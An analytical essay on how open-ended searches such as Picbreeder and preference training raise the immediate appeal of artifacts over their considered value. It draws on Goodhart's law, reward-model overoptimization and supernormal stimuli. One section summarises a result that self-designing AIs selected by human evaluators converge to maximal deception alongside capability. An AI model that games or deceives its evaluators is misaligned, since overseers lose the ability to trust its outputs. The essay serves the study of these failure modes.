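# How open-ended search exploits the attention and taste of its human evaluators

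## How people steer an open-ended search by choosing what interests them

An *open-ended search* is a process that keeps producing new artifacts, such as pictures, tunes, robot controllers or pieces of text, with no fixed goal. The *generator* is what produces the artifacts, and it can be an evolutionary algorithm, a trained model, or creators competing on a platform. The *evaluator* is the person, or the model standing in for a person, whose choices decide which artifacts survive. Over a long search, the artifacts come to fit whatever the evaluator responds to, which may not be what the evaluator would endorse after a longer look.

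Picbreeder, a website that opened to the public in August 2007, is a well-documented search of this kind. Its evaluators were ordinary internet users.

### A session on Picbreeder

A user opens the program and sees 15 images. If she starts from scratch, they are simple geometric patterns. She clicks on the ones she likes, from one to 14 of them, and presses a button marked Evolve. The program copies these parents with random changes (mutation), may mix them if she picked several (crossover), and fills the screen with 15 offspring. Then she chooses again. She doesn't have to give reasons for her choices, and she can change her mind halfway. If an egg mutates into something like a teapot, for example, she can pursue the teapot instead. When one image satisfies her, she selects it alone and presses Publish. It then appears on the site, where anyone else can *branch* from it by starting their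 own session from its offspring.

The program mutates a small network of mathematical functions that draws the picture. It gives the network the position of one pixel (its horizontal and vertical coordinates and its distance from the centre), and the network returns a colour for that pixel. The program repeats this for every pixel to produce the whole image. The functions come from a short list that includes bell curves and sine waves. A bell curve is symmetric about its peak, so a network that passes the horizontal coordinate through one tends to draw things with matching left and right halves. A sine wave produces repetition, such as stripes. According to Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2017), in *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System*, each connection in the network has some chance of getting a new strength, drawn at random around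 the old one, and the networks start tiny and grow because the program occasionally adds a connection or a node.

In *interactive evolution*, a person picks the parents of each generation in place of a computed fitness score. Its standing weakness is that a single user typically gets bored and gives up after 10 to 20 generations, often before anything good has appeared. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011), who built the Picbreeder site, explain in *Picbreeder* that they addressed this with branching, which lets users start from an already published image. The average published image came from a session of about 20 generations, but its full ancestry covered about 151 generations, spread over nearly ten earlier published images. About 88% of the images on the site branched from another.

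Branching also lets people with different tastes work separately. An earlier project, Living Image, had visitors vote on a single shared population and bred a new generation after every 300 votes. Fourteen months and 8,346 votes produced 25 generations, and voters who wanted different pictures couldn't avoid cancelling each other out. On Picbreeder, each stretch of a lineage follows one person's taste, and the next person can take it in any direction. The site as a whole has no goal, though individual users may arrive with one.

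### Why people do the judging

An ordinary evolutionary algorithm needs a score for each candidate, and nobody has a formula for how interesting a picture is. Random selection does not help. When Picbreeder's builders used it to evolve networks, they got patterns with some structure but nothing recognisable. Novelty search, which rewards candidates only for differing from earlier ones, works surprisingly well on small problems but poorly in very large search spaces, such as the space of images.

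One might instead pick a good image and have the algorithm breed towards it. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried this with six existing Picbreeder images. They used the site's algorithm and the same kind of network, but replaced the user's choices with a score for resemblance to the target, computed from each pixel's grey value and the change between neighbouring pixels. They ran the search 20 times for each target, with a population of 150 and up to 30,000 generations per run.

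| Target image | Generations when first found on Picbreeder | Automated runs that reached it (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

The skull took 74 generations of 15 images, or about 1,100 pictures, while one failed run could breed 4.5 million. Woolley and Stanley explain the failure by looking at the skull's ancestors, which resemble a crescent, a donut and a dish. Users kept those pictures because they liked them as they were. A search that scored pictures on their resemblance to a skull would have discarded them.

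The resemblance score worked well in a preliminary test, which counts against the obvious objection that it was a bad one. When evolution started with the right network structure for the simple pattern and had to find only the connection strengths, it succeeded in 19 of 20 runs. More fundamentally, a better score would make things worse, because it would give the donut an even lower rating for not looking like a skull.

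The failure seems specific to this kind of evolutionary search, not common to every method that has a target. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) reports reproducing the skull in full with gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, which repeatedly computes how to nudge each connection to reduce the error. This worked on a rearranged version of the original network but failed on the raw one. The copy was also disorganised inside. Changing one connection in the original might widen the skull's mouth, while the same change in the copy distorted the image meaninglessly. Gradient descent also had the finished skull to copy, pixel by pixel, so it can't help someone who wants a good picture that does not exist yet.

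Second, nobody had asked Picbreeder's users to produce a skull either, and Woolley and Stanley note that re-evolving it from scratch is virtually impossible even for a person. So the experiment is good evidence that resemblance to a distant target is a poor guide, but rather weaker evidence that human interest is a good one. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (Woolley and Stanley, 2013) comes closer to a direct test. A user picked promising behaviours among simulated robots in a maze full of dead ends, and could run short bursts of novelty search between choices. This combination did three to four times better than novelty search alone, and was eight to ten times faster by the clock, even including the time the user took to choose. However, the maze had an exit, so the user could judge behaviours by whether they seemed likely to lead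 there, whereas someone breeding pictures can judge only the images on the next screen.

### Putting a model in the user's place

Researchers who want open-ended AI systems, ones that keep making discoveries unprompted, face the same lack of a formula. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives a stricter definition of open-endedness than the one above and includes the evaluator in it. An observer sees a system's artifacts up to time *t* and tries to predict the one that will appear at a later time *T*, with expected error ℓ(*t*, *T*). The system is *novel* if for every *t* and *T* there is some still later *T*′ with ℓ(*t*, *T*′) > ℓ(*t*, *T*), so an observer who stopped learning at *t* would always find some later artifact harder to predict. It is *learnable* if a longer history reduces the error, that is, if ℓ(*t*′, *T*)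 < ℓ(*t*, *T*) whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*. An open-ended system is both. Television static fails because once an observer has learned that the dots are random, nothing further surprises them.

The observer expresses interest by choosing ℓ, which sets the features of an artifact that are worth predicting, and two observers can choose differently. This is a reasonable way to handle a subjective notion, but the observer still has to work out what is interesting, and neither condition requires the artifacts to be any good. Hughes and colleagues recognize that a system might end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins. They suggest keeping people in the loop, with Picbreeder as the precedent, and also discuss a "proxy observer" inside the system that steers it towards what a human would find new and interesting.

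*OMNI: Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness* (2023) proposes such a proxy for agents that learn one task after another. Many tasks are learnable but pointless, such as endless slight variations, so these agents need a way to pick out the worthwhile ones. OMNI uses a foundation model, a large model trained on an enormous amount of human writing, on the reasoning that it has learned from this writing what people find interesting.

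*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) adds a second check after each task is written. One model writes a new task and the code for its environment while looking at a small batch of related earlier tasks. The system then retrieves the most similar tasks from its whole archive, and a model of interestingness judges whether the new task is novel, surprising or worthwhile compared with them. *OMNI-EPIC* compares this to a researcher who has an idea and then searches the literature to see whether it is new. The system separates writing from judging because evaluating a solution is often easier for models than producing one. Researchers have since rerun Picbreeder with vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, in place of human users.

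All this assumes that the model of interestingness matches the taste of the people it stands in for. In the position paper *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) warn that such a model might be misaligned with human values. They argue that a system that follows it could then produce artifacts that are novel but uninformative, misleading or narrowly repetitive, and that people will find it harder to catch the problem as the artifacts grow more complex. The paper reports no measured case of this failure. It also doesn't present human judges as a complete remedy, since people can inspect only so many artifacts and understand only some of them.

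### Preference training

People also select outputs when developers train chatbots. A language model that has only learned to continue text can produce many different replies to the same request, and only some are useful. *Preference training* adjusts the model so that people, or a model of their judgements, rate its outputs higher. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect a large number of comparisons, in each of which a person reads a request with two candidate replies and marks the better one. That person may have guidelines to follow, but doesn't need to be able to write down a formula for a good reply, just as a Picbreeder user doesn't need one for a good picture.

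Training calls for judgements on far more replies than people can read, so the developers first train a *reward model*: a model that learns from the human comparisons to predict which output people would prefer. It takes a request and a reply and returns a single number, *r*. A common formula puts the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B at 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the language model's internal weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. (Some methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model on the comparisons directly.)

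Picbreeder and preference training both have people choose which candidates they like, then use those choices to shape the next batch. A Picbreeder user sees every generation herself, and her taste can change along the way. In preference training, a reward model stands in for human evaluators. It stays fixed until someone retrains it, and it can score an enormous number of replies that no person has read. It also merges many people's choices into one score, much as Living Image did with its votes, and passes on any bias it has learned. Picbreeder makes random changes and lets the user choose among the results, whereas preference training uses gradient updates to change the model's weights in a direction calculated to raise the score. If that score differs from people's actual preferences somewhere, gradient updates would probably find the discrepancy faster. It is doubtful that preference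 training counts as open-ended search, since Hughes and colleagues class it as learning from feedback collected beforehand and contrast it with a system that keeps generating new knowledge, but it is included here because human choices guide its selection.

### Immediate appeal and considered value

A shopper lies on two mattresses for a minute each and buys the softer one. A month later her back hurts, and she wishes she had bought the other. The softer mattress really was more comfortable for that minute, so she had reported her preference accurately, and nobody had lied to her.

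The showroom measured *immediate appeal*, which is how strongly an artifact draws a choice, click or high rating at the moment of judgement. But she wanted *considered value*, which is how good she would judge the artifact to be with enough time, information and experience of it. Both are her own judgements, so the distinction doesn't require anyone else to overrule her taste. The two often agree. Someone who breeds a picture to look at, and likes looking at it, probably has what she wanted. They can differ more when the artifact is a long answer whose errors take an hour to find.

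One bad mattress purchase matters little, but suppose the manufacturer keeps whichever design wins a one-minute test, makes ten variations of it, tests those the same way, and repeats this for years. The tests measure only how a mattress feels in the first minute, so if extra softness stops being good for sleepers beyond some point, they won't detect it. Any search that relies on human judges raises the same question of what accumulates when designs are selected for immediate appeal but people want what they would value after consideration.

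Among Picbreeder's published images, Secretan and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.95 between the number of generations behind an image and the number of nodes in its network. The correlation between generations and the average user rating was only 0.088, so images with more generations behind them tended to have larger networks but were rated hardly any higher. The researchers compare this with painting, where people still love the Mona Lisa after five centuries of further work. The ratings are limited evidence because the average image received fewer than two, and they reflect quick judgements rather than what users thought of the images a month later.

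## What it means for a search to exploit its evaluators

A search exploits its evaluators when selection raises the immediate appeal of its artifacts more than it raises their considered value. *Exploitation* is this excess, and it can occur without anyone intending it. A manufacturer who keeps whichever mattress wins a one-minute test may believe that softer beds are better, and a program that mutates pictures has no beliefs about them.

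The definition compares two changes, so they need a common scale. One could ask people to rate an artifact out of ten, first at a glance and again after a month with it. Suppose that over many rounds of selection the first rating rises from 5 to 9, while the second rises from 5 to 6. Three of the four points gained in the first rating are exploitation. The artifacts also got slightly better, so a search can exploit people without leaving them worse off than when it began.

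### Value, bias and luck

Write the score that an evaluator gives an artifact as

S = V + B + e

Here V is considered value, and B is bias, the amount by which her quick judgement reliably overrates or underrates this artifact. Noise, e, is the part of the score that would change if she judged the same artifact again, because of things like her mood or where the picture sat on the screen. Immediate appeal is V + B, the score without the noise, and exploitation is growth in B.

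Suppose the three parts are independent and normal (each follows a bell curve), and measure each from its average, so that a typical artifact scores zero. The evaluator looks at *n* artifacts and keeps the one with the highest score. The highest of *n* draws from a bell curve lies, on average, some number *c* of standard deviations above the mean. For 15 draws, the number of images on a Picbreeder screen, *c* is about 1.74. The winner's expected score is therefore *c*σ_S, where σ_S² is the sum of the three variances. And if all we know about an artifact is its score, our best estimate of its considered value is the score times σ_V²/σ_S². Putting these together:

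expected gain in V = *c*σ_V²/σ_S

The gains in B and e have the same form, each with its own variance in the numerator. So selection divides the gain among the parts in proportion to their variances, regardless of which part anyone cares about.

As an invented example, suppose the variances are 1 for value, 1 for bias and 2 for noise, so that σ_S is 2. The best of 15 artifacts then has an expected score of 3.47, of which 0.87 comes from value, 0.87 from bias and 1.74 from noise. If the evaluator quickly rates the winner again, the noise drops out and the expected score falls to about 1.74. If she rates it after living with it for a month, the bias drops out too and the expected score falls to 0.87. The first drop comes from random error, and only the second comes from bias.

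Noise also doesn't build up over generations. In a second invented case, each winner becomes the parent of the next 15 artifacts. The offspring copy its value and bias, with mutations of variance 0.04 in value and 0.36 in bias, and every judgement has noise of variance 0.60. These numbers assume that making a picture more striking is easier than making it better. σ_S is then 1, and each generation adds about 0.07 to value and 0.62 to bias. After 20 generations, value has risen by about 1.4 and bias by about 12.5. Noise adds about 1.0 to each winner's score, but the offspring don't inherit it, so its contribution is still about 1.0 in the last generation.

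### Popularity, deceit and Goodhart's law

Popularity alone is not a sign of exploitation. If millions of people choose a song and would still think as well of it after a year, V accounts for its score. A song can even be more popular than it deserves without any search exploiting its listeners. If a successful film happens to use the song, for instance, the film inflates its score, and selection among variants plays no part. Selection would start to inflate scores if songwriters repeatedly copied the songs that did well, making small changes each time.

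Exploitation is also distinct from deceit. A seller who lies about what is inside a mattress deceives his customer, but no selection is involved. A lineage of pictures can grow more symmetrical because users have a weakness for symmetry, even if nobody lies to them. The two can also occur together, as when selection favours the thumbnails of a video maker who knows they mislead. Selection also favours the thumbnails of a rival who copies them because they seem to work, and who may not know that they mislead.

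All this is close to *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways for a proxy to come apart from the goal. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, illustrates them with height and skill at basketball:

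- In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects the error in it. Height helps, but a random seven-foot man would probably not play as well as the best player, who is 6′3″.
- In *extremal* Goodhart, the proxy reaches values where its old relationship with the goal breaks down. The tallest man on record stood 8′11″ and needed leg braces to walk.
- In *causal* Goodhart, someone changes the proxy by a route that doesn't affect the goal, like a person who takes up basketball in the hope of growing taller.
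- In *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent with a different goal interferes, as when aspiring players lie about their height.

Selecting the top scorer is a case of regressional Goodhart whether the error is bias or noise, and Manheim and Garrabrant say this is unavoidable with an inexact measure. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that regressional Goodhart doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. Defining exploitation as growth in bias partly answers this objection, because it excludes the bad luck of a single choice.

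Exploitation can also be causal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model that learns to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting on its score then produces longer answers that are no better. Only adversarial exploitation needs an agent with its own goal, and the definition of exploitation includes that kind without requiring such an agent in every case.

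### When considered value falls

Considered value rose in both invented examples. With independent normal parts it cannot fall, because *c*σ_V²/σ_S cannot be negative. The problem in that case is waste, since nine-tenths of the rise in appeal over the 20 generations went into bias.

Value can fall if bias and value trade off, as they do when extra softness makes a bed more pleasant for a minute but worse for the back. Let *k* be the covariance between V and B, which is negative when they trade off. The gain in value becomes *c*(σ_V² + *k*)/σ_S, with σ_S² now including 2*k*, so value falls once *k* is below −σ_V². Equivalently, it falls when the correlation between V and B is below −σ_V/σ_B. In the 20-generation example that threshold is −1/3, which isn't a very strong trade-off. With a correlation of −0.5, value would drop by about 0.7 while bias rose by 11.1, and scores would still rise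 nearly as much as they did without the trade-off.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive the equivalent result for very strong selection on a noiseless score. The goal's share of the gain approaches (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*), where *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* is the variance of the error, and *c* is their covariance. They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which rules out a fall in the goal. Exploitation by a long search is worrying mainly where that assumption fails and appeal varies more easily than value.

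The bell curves also matter because they make very large errors extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, keep the error independent of the goal but change its distribution. With normal errors, the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers falls extremely slowly as selection tightens. If the errors instead follow a power law, which makes huge values far more common, and have a thicker tail than the goal, that correlation can become negative. They suggest that under such errors it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between score and goal. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is 14%. Picking one image in 15 keeps about 7%, which would require a correlation of roughly 0.998, and a quick human judgement of a picture is unlikely to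 be that accurate.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if the error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than value does, the expected value of what survives returns to the ordinary average as selection gets stricter. Suppose one picture in a million happens to contain a pattern people find almost irresistible. A large enough search will find that pattern, and the rest of the picture will be whatever came with it. Value can therefore lose its earlier gains even when there is no trade-off between value and error, though in this theorem it falls only to its starting point. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a fall in value without limit by assuming that the worst candidates have the most extreme errors.

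These theorems rest on assumed distributions. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in practice, and without such studies it's hard to say which of these results applies to human taste.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case that a long search will exploit its evaluators rests on five premises:

1. Evaluators have stable biases.
2. The generator can vary the features that trigger them.
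3. New variants inherit those features from the ones that people chose.
4. Selection repeats.
5. Nothing penalises the bias.

Bias accumulates if all five conditions hold. The arithmetic above assumes they do, so changing one at a time shows how much each contributes. The table does this for the invented 20-generation run.

| Change to the run | Gain in considered value | Gain in bias |
|---|---|---|
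| None | 1.4 | 12.5 |
| Half the judges overrate a feature, the other half underrate it equally | 1.4 | 0 on average |
| The generator cannot vary the feature | 1.7 | 0 |
| Offspring keep only half of the parent's gains | 0.14 | 1.25 |
| One choice among 300 artifacts, not 20 choices among 15 | 0.12 | 1.0 |

A search can exploit a bias only if the bias lasts as long as the search does. One Picbreeder user may tire of stripes during a session, and the next user to branch from her picture may not like stripes at all. A published image usually descends from a chain of such sessions, so the changes of user filter out individual tastes and leave the biases that nearly everyone shares. A fixed reward model is the extreme case, because its biases don't change.

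A search can exploit a bias toward a feature only if it can vary that feature, so a weakness for faces has no effect in a search that can't draw them. The gain of 12.5 is about 21 times the standard deviation of bias among siblings, and most real features would reach a limit long before that. For example, a picture can't be more than perfectly symmetrical. But a limit doesn't guarantee a good outcome. *Goodhart Taxonomy* describes a goal and a proxy that correlate under ordinary conditions, where all possible outcomes lie inside a ball. Picking the outcome with the highest proxy from a modest sample improves both, but picking from an enormous sample leads to the edge of the ball, where the proxy is greatest and the goal is only average.

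*Inheritance.* Picbreeder and preference training both fit this premise well, since each round builds on the last. Creators who imitate one another's successes probably fit it less well, because they may copy the wrong feature or copy the right one badly. Judging by the table, poor copying limits both bias and value.

The 20 choices in the original run involve 300 artifacts in total. Someone who picked her favourite from 300 unrelated artifacts would gain only a twelfth of the bias. Repetition seems to me the least doubtful premise in the searches that matter here, since they are designed to repeat the selection.

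In practice, a search usually faces some penalty. People get bored or complain, and preference training usually penalises drift. But the drift penalty isn't aimed at bias, and it also slows improvements in value. It may not help much when errors are heavy-tailed. According to Majka and El-Mhamdi's summary, *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that in this case there is always some way for a model to combine a very high score and a low penalty with low true value. A more hopeful possibility is that evaluators learn to resist being exploited.

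### The Game of Presence

Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002), in *Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution*, examine that possibility with a deliberately trivial game. A *reactor* decides how much effort *x* to spend on an *actor*, who is either present or absent. The reactor could be a female bird deciding how much to invest in breeding, and the actor a male who may or may not be in the territory. Effort spent on an absent actor is wasted. If the actor is present, the payoffs are:

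actor: *x*

reactor: *x* − *x*²

The actor always gains from more effort. The reactor does best at *x* = 0.5, where the slope of her payoff, 1 − 2*x*, is zero. At that point the actor gets 0.5 and the reactor gets 0.25. At an effort of 0.8, the actor would get 0.8 and the reactor only 0.16. If reactors know whether an actor is there, 0.5 is stable because selection corrects any drift away from it.

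A real bird has to work out from what she sees and hears whether a male is there, and males can change how they look. The simulation therefore gives each actor one appearance from a fixed set, and each reactor a separate response, between 0 and 1, to every appearance. There are 100 actors and 100 reactors. In each generation every actor meets every reactor, and individuals reproduce in proportion to their payoffs. One per cent of the new individuals are mutants. A mutant actor switches to a random appearance, and a mutant reactor replaces one of its responses with a random number. Every run lasts 15,000 generations and starts with all reactors giving the optimal response, 0.5, to every appearance.

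The effort stays at its optimum when only one appearance is possible. With two or more, the system is unstable, and actors extract more effort when they have more appearances to choose from. The most common appearance changes about once every 70 to 250 generations.

Reactors fail to protect themselves because selection can only correct responses that they use. Responses to appearances that no actor currently has don't affect anyone's payoff, so selection doesn't correct mutations in them. Eventually reactors would give, say, 0.8 to an appearance they have never met. When an actor mutates to have that appearance, its descendants spread quickly. Selection then lowers that response, but meanwhile the responses to abandoned appearances have started to drift.

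Enquist and colleagues also tested reactors with better defences and actors with fewer advantages. When half the appearances carried a penalty of 0.1 for the actor, actors still used them often, and manipulation was only somewhat lower. Replacing the list of separate responses with a small neural network, which generalises from familiar appearances to new ones, reduced manipulation without ending it. Giving the network more receptors made it easier to manipulate on average, perhaps because an evaluator who can perceive more differences can also be influenced in more ways.

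In the neural-network version, the researchers then froze one side at a time. With the reactors frozen, actors became better at manipulating them, and with the actors frozen, reactors evolved back to the optimal effort. Rice's 1996 experiment with fruit flies, which Enquist and colleagues describe, similarly let males evolve while preventing females from evolving. After 30 to 40 generations, the males had become better at mating with females that had already mated, and the females paired with them died at a higher rate. Like these females, a reward model that nobody retrains stays fixed while the system it evaluates adapts to it.

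Enquist and colleagues draw three conditions for manipulation from this. Many strategies must be available, with new ones arising from time to time. One side must observe the other before deciding, so that what it observes can influence its decision. The two sides' interests must also conflict. A picture-breeding site plainly meets the first two conditions. Conflict is less obvious because a picture has no interests, but the simulated actors have none in any ordinary sense either. Conflict here requires only that selection favor eliciting more response than is good for the responder.

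The analogy is limited because the game measures what is good for the reactor by reproduction. By that measure, Enquist and colleagues can treat music, films and paintings as a kind of manipulation that takes people's time away from having children and has developed far too fast for humans to evolve defences. The conclusion may be the opposite if we judge by considered value. If someone has fewer children and more music, and is entirely happy with the exchange, she has not been exploited in the sense used here.

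### Rewarding capability and deception together

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, applies similar reasoning to AI systems that design their own successors. People decide how much computing power each system's descendants get, and this serves as reproductive fitness. Harris proves that if fitness is a sum, *f* = *f*_C + *f*_D, where *f*_C comes from genuine capability and *f*_D from deceiving the human evaluators, then the population's average capability and average deception both converge to the highest levels they can reach.

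If we plot capability on one axis and deception on the other, the reachable combinations fill a rectangle. Total fitness is greatest at the top right corner, where both are at their maximum, so a population that converges to the greatest total fitness converges to that corner.

The result depends on several assumptions. Fitness must have an upper bound, and the two traits must pass to successors independently, so that a deceptive system is neither more nor less likely to design a capable one. Harris also assumes *η-locking*, which means that every system has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a copy of itself that will only ever produce further identical copies. This preserves the fitness the population has already reached. Without further assumptions of this sort, fitness might not rise at all. And if deception used up resources needed for capability, the population might not be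 able to reach the top right corner.

Compared with S = V + B + e, the proposition adds that a population can become as capable as possible while also becoming as deceptive as possible, so evidence that the systems are getting better doesn't show that their evaluators are safe. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests, which could remove the selection for deceiving people, though systems might still find ways to game the tests. But it is hard to see what an objective test would be for artifacts that people value for being interesting or beautiful.

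### Is anything valuable apart from what people choose?

One might object that V does not exist, and that a critic who says people "really" value something other than what they choose is replacing their taste with the critic's own. Economists, after all, often infer what people prefer from what they choose.

But the woman who bought the soft mattress and wants to return it a month later has made two conflicting choices, both without a critic's help. Someone who holds that only choices matter still has to decide which one to count, and that principle gives no reason to prefer the one she made after a minute.

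Her later judgement counts for more only if it changed because she learned more about the mattress, as it would if the mattress gave her backache. After a month she may instead dislike it because her neighbour sneered at it, or defend it because she can't bear to have wasted the money. It is harder to settle how long she needs to learn enough, and there may be no single answer. So a claim of exploitation should name the people and the interval, for instance that a search raised these users' one-minute ratings without changing their one-month ratings. If someone's judgement kept reversing however much she learned, there would be no stable considered value to compare with, and the objection would be right about her.

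A taste acquired through exposure is a harder case. Suppose someone hates her first cup of coffee and loves her fiftieth. Her first impression may have underrated coffee, which would make B negative. Or fifty cups of anything might have had the same effect, in which case her considered judgement reflects only what somebody kept serving her. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender whose suggestions change the user's preferences, and find that pursuing the measured score can harm the true goal even in that very simple setting. It would help to know whether she dislikes some other drinks she has had just as often, and whether she would stand by her taste after learning how she acquired it. If both are true, the taste is as much hers as any other. If not, the search has been changing V as well as B, and we can't use the model to determine how much of the rise to call exploitation.

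People sometimes reject a work at first and admire it later. *Moby-Dick* sold poorly in Herman Melville's lifetime and gained its great reputation decades after his death. A search that bred from the best early sellers would have dropped it. This is a real drawback of relying on immediate appeal, but it isn't exploitation, because nothing rose in appeal beyond its value. The first readers also may not have been wrong about their own considered value, since some of them may have read every page with care and still disliked the book. Considered value belongs to particular evaluators, and later readers' admiration is evidence about a different group, who may also have heard beforehand that the book was a masterpiece.

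A guilty pleasure can look like exploitation even when it isn't. A woman might watch a silly dating programme every week that she would never call great television. When she thinks about it calmly, she doesn't want to give it up, because she likes having an hour in which nothing matters. Its considered value to her is high. But if she meant to watch one episode and the service kept her watching for six, she might value the first hour and still wish she had gone to bed instead of watching the other five.

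## Supernormal stimuli and how selection produces them

The argument that a long search will exploit its evaluators assumes that they have stable biases. Biologists have studied such biases in birds since the mid-twentieth century, when Niko Tinbergen and his students offered nesting birds plaster eggs of various sizes and markings. Most birds preferred a dummy that was larger, more strongly coloured or more boldly marked than their own eggs. Small songbirds that lay pale blue eggs with grey dapples chose to sit on a bright blue dummy with black polka dots, though it was so large that they kept sliding off.

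Such a dummy is a *supernormal stimulus*, an exaggerated stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural stimulus for which the response evolved. Sitting on an egg is useful to a bird because it hatches the egg, and a plaster egg can't hatch. So the bird's stronger response to the dummy comes from a *receiver bias*, a tendency to respond more strongly to some features than the response's purpose warrants. A bird can't report a considered judgement, but if hatching stands in for considered value, the dummy scores highly on B and has no V.

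### The gull chick and the red rod

A newly hatched herring gull begs by pecking at the red patch on its parent's yellow bill, and the parent brings up food. Tinbergen showed chicks model heads with different bills and patches to find out which features made them peck. He then tried to improve on the real bill with a long, thin red rod that had three white rings near the tip. The rod looks very little like a gull, but according to the Peninsula Clarion, an Alaskan newspaper, it drew 26% more pecks than a realistic plaster model of a gull's head and bill.

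Tinbergen also reported, more famously, that chicks prefer a red patch to patches of other colours. Machteld (2013) recounts that the biologist Carel ten Cate later examined the original data sheets and models, which Tinbergen had left behind when he moved from Leiden to Oxford, and found that they didn't match the published accounts. In the original data, chicks pecked more at a black patch. Tinbergen had come to think that the black-patch result was due to his own mistake, because he had shown the red-patched model more often than the others, and he adjusted the figures to allow for it.

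ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, ran both the experiment that Tinbergen had carried out and the one that he later described but never did. When the red patch appeared more often than the rest, it was not the favourite. When all the patches appeared equally often, it was. So Tinbergen's correction was roughly right, though he had no experiment to support it at the time. The chicks also lost interest in whatever they saw most, which is the same brake on selection as a Picbreeder user getting bored with stripes.

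It is still unclear why the rod works. Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck suggested that a chick crouching in the nest first sees its parent's bill from below, where the red patch looks long and thin. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested this by showing incubator-hatched chicks a rod, a card model of a head in profile and a card model of a head from underneath. She found little support for the suggestion, but some evidence that chicks might peck at the rod because they are looking for worms. When she offered them food, they chose items that were red, thin or striped, like the rod. Earlier researchers had noticed that chicks peeped at realistic model heads but were fairly quiet in front of rods, even while pecking at them vigorously.

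If that is right, the rod may work less as an exaggerated beak than as a very good worm, and peck counts can't distinguish the two. Ross-Smith could not rule out a third possibility, that the preference is an accident of how the chick's nervous system works. Whatever the cause, the bias seems to be older than the red patch. Adult laughing gulls have no such patch, yet their chicks peck at the patch on a model of a species that has one. If a parent happened to grow a red patch, its chicks would already have been ready to respond to it.

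The natural stimulus also may not be the most effective one a species produces. Arctic terns have plain red beaks in the breeding season, when their chicks hatch, and black-tipped ones in winter. Quine and Cullen (1964) found in *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura* that the chicks pecked more at a red beak with a black tip than at a plain red one.

### Illusions, strong preferences and adversarial examples

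A supernormal stimulus can work without being misperceived. The songbird responds to the dummy egg because the egg really is enormous. An illusion, by contrast, makes someone wrong about what is in front of her. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle looks bigger among small circles than among large ones, though its size hasn't changed.

A strong preference may also be appropriate, as when a bird always chooses its own eggs over pebbles. To call a stimulus supernormal, we have to compare it with a natural stimulus and know what the response is for, which is often easy with eggs but rather hard with paintings.

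An *adversarial example* is an input altered to make a neural network give the wrong output, often by changes too faint for a person to notice. The same alteration often fools other networks, but a person usually sees nothing in it that would explain the error. A supernormal stimulus noticeably exaggerates something that the response normally relies on, such as size or contrast. One image can do both, and then the size of the response isn't enough to tell the two effects apart.

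### Peak shift

Animals rarely meet exactly the same stimulus twice, so they *generalise*, responding to a new stimulus according to how much it resembles those they know. If resemblance alone determined the response, the familiar, rewarded stimulus would get the strongest one.

Ghirlanda and Enquist's *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* describes a 1959 experiment in which this expectation fails. Hanson rewarded pigeons for responding to light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres, but not for responding to light of a second wavelength. When he then tested them on a range of colours, they responded most strongly to one on the far side of 550 nanometres from the unrewarded colour, although they had never been rewarded for it. The peak moved further when the two training colours were closer together, and it did not shift when there was no unrewarded colour. Psychologists call this effect *peak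 shift*.

A traditional explanation, due to Spence and Hull, adds two bell curves. Reward creates a tendency to respond that is strongest at the rewarded stimulus, and lack of reward creates a tendency to hold back that is strongest at the unrewarded one. Put the rewarded stimulus at 0 and the unrewarded one at −1, and suppose that the second tendency is half as strong as the first:

response = exp(−*x*²/2) − ½ exp(−(*x* + 1)²/2)

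| Stimulus *x* | Tendency to respond | Tendency to hold back | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (unrewarded) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 0 (rewarded) | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The response peaks near *x* = 0.29. The first curve is flat at its top, so a small step to the right of 0 barely lowers it, while the second curve falls steeply over the same step. The peak shifts less when the unrewarded stimulus is farther away, as Hanson found. It moves only to 0.11 if that stimulus is at −2, and hardly moves at all if it is at −3.

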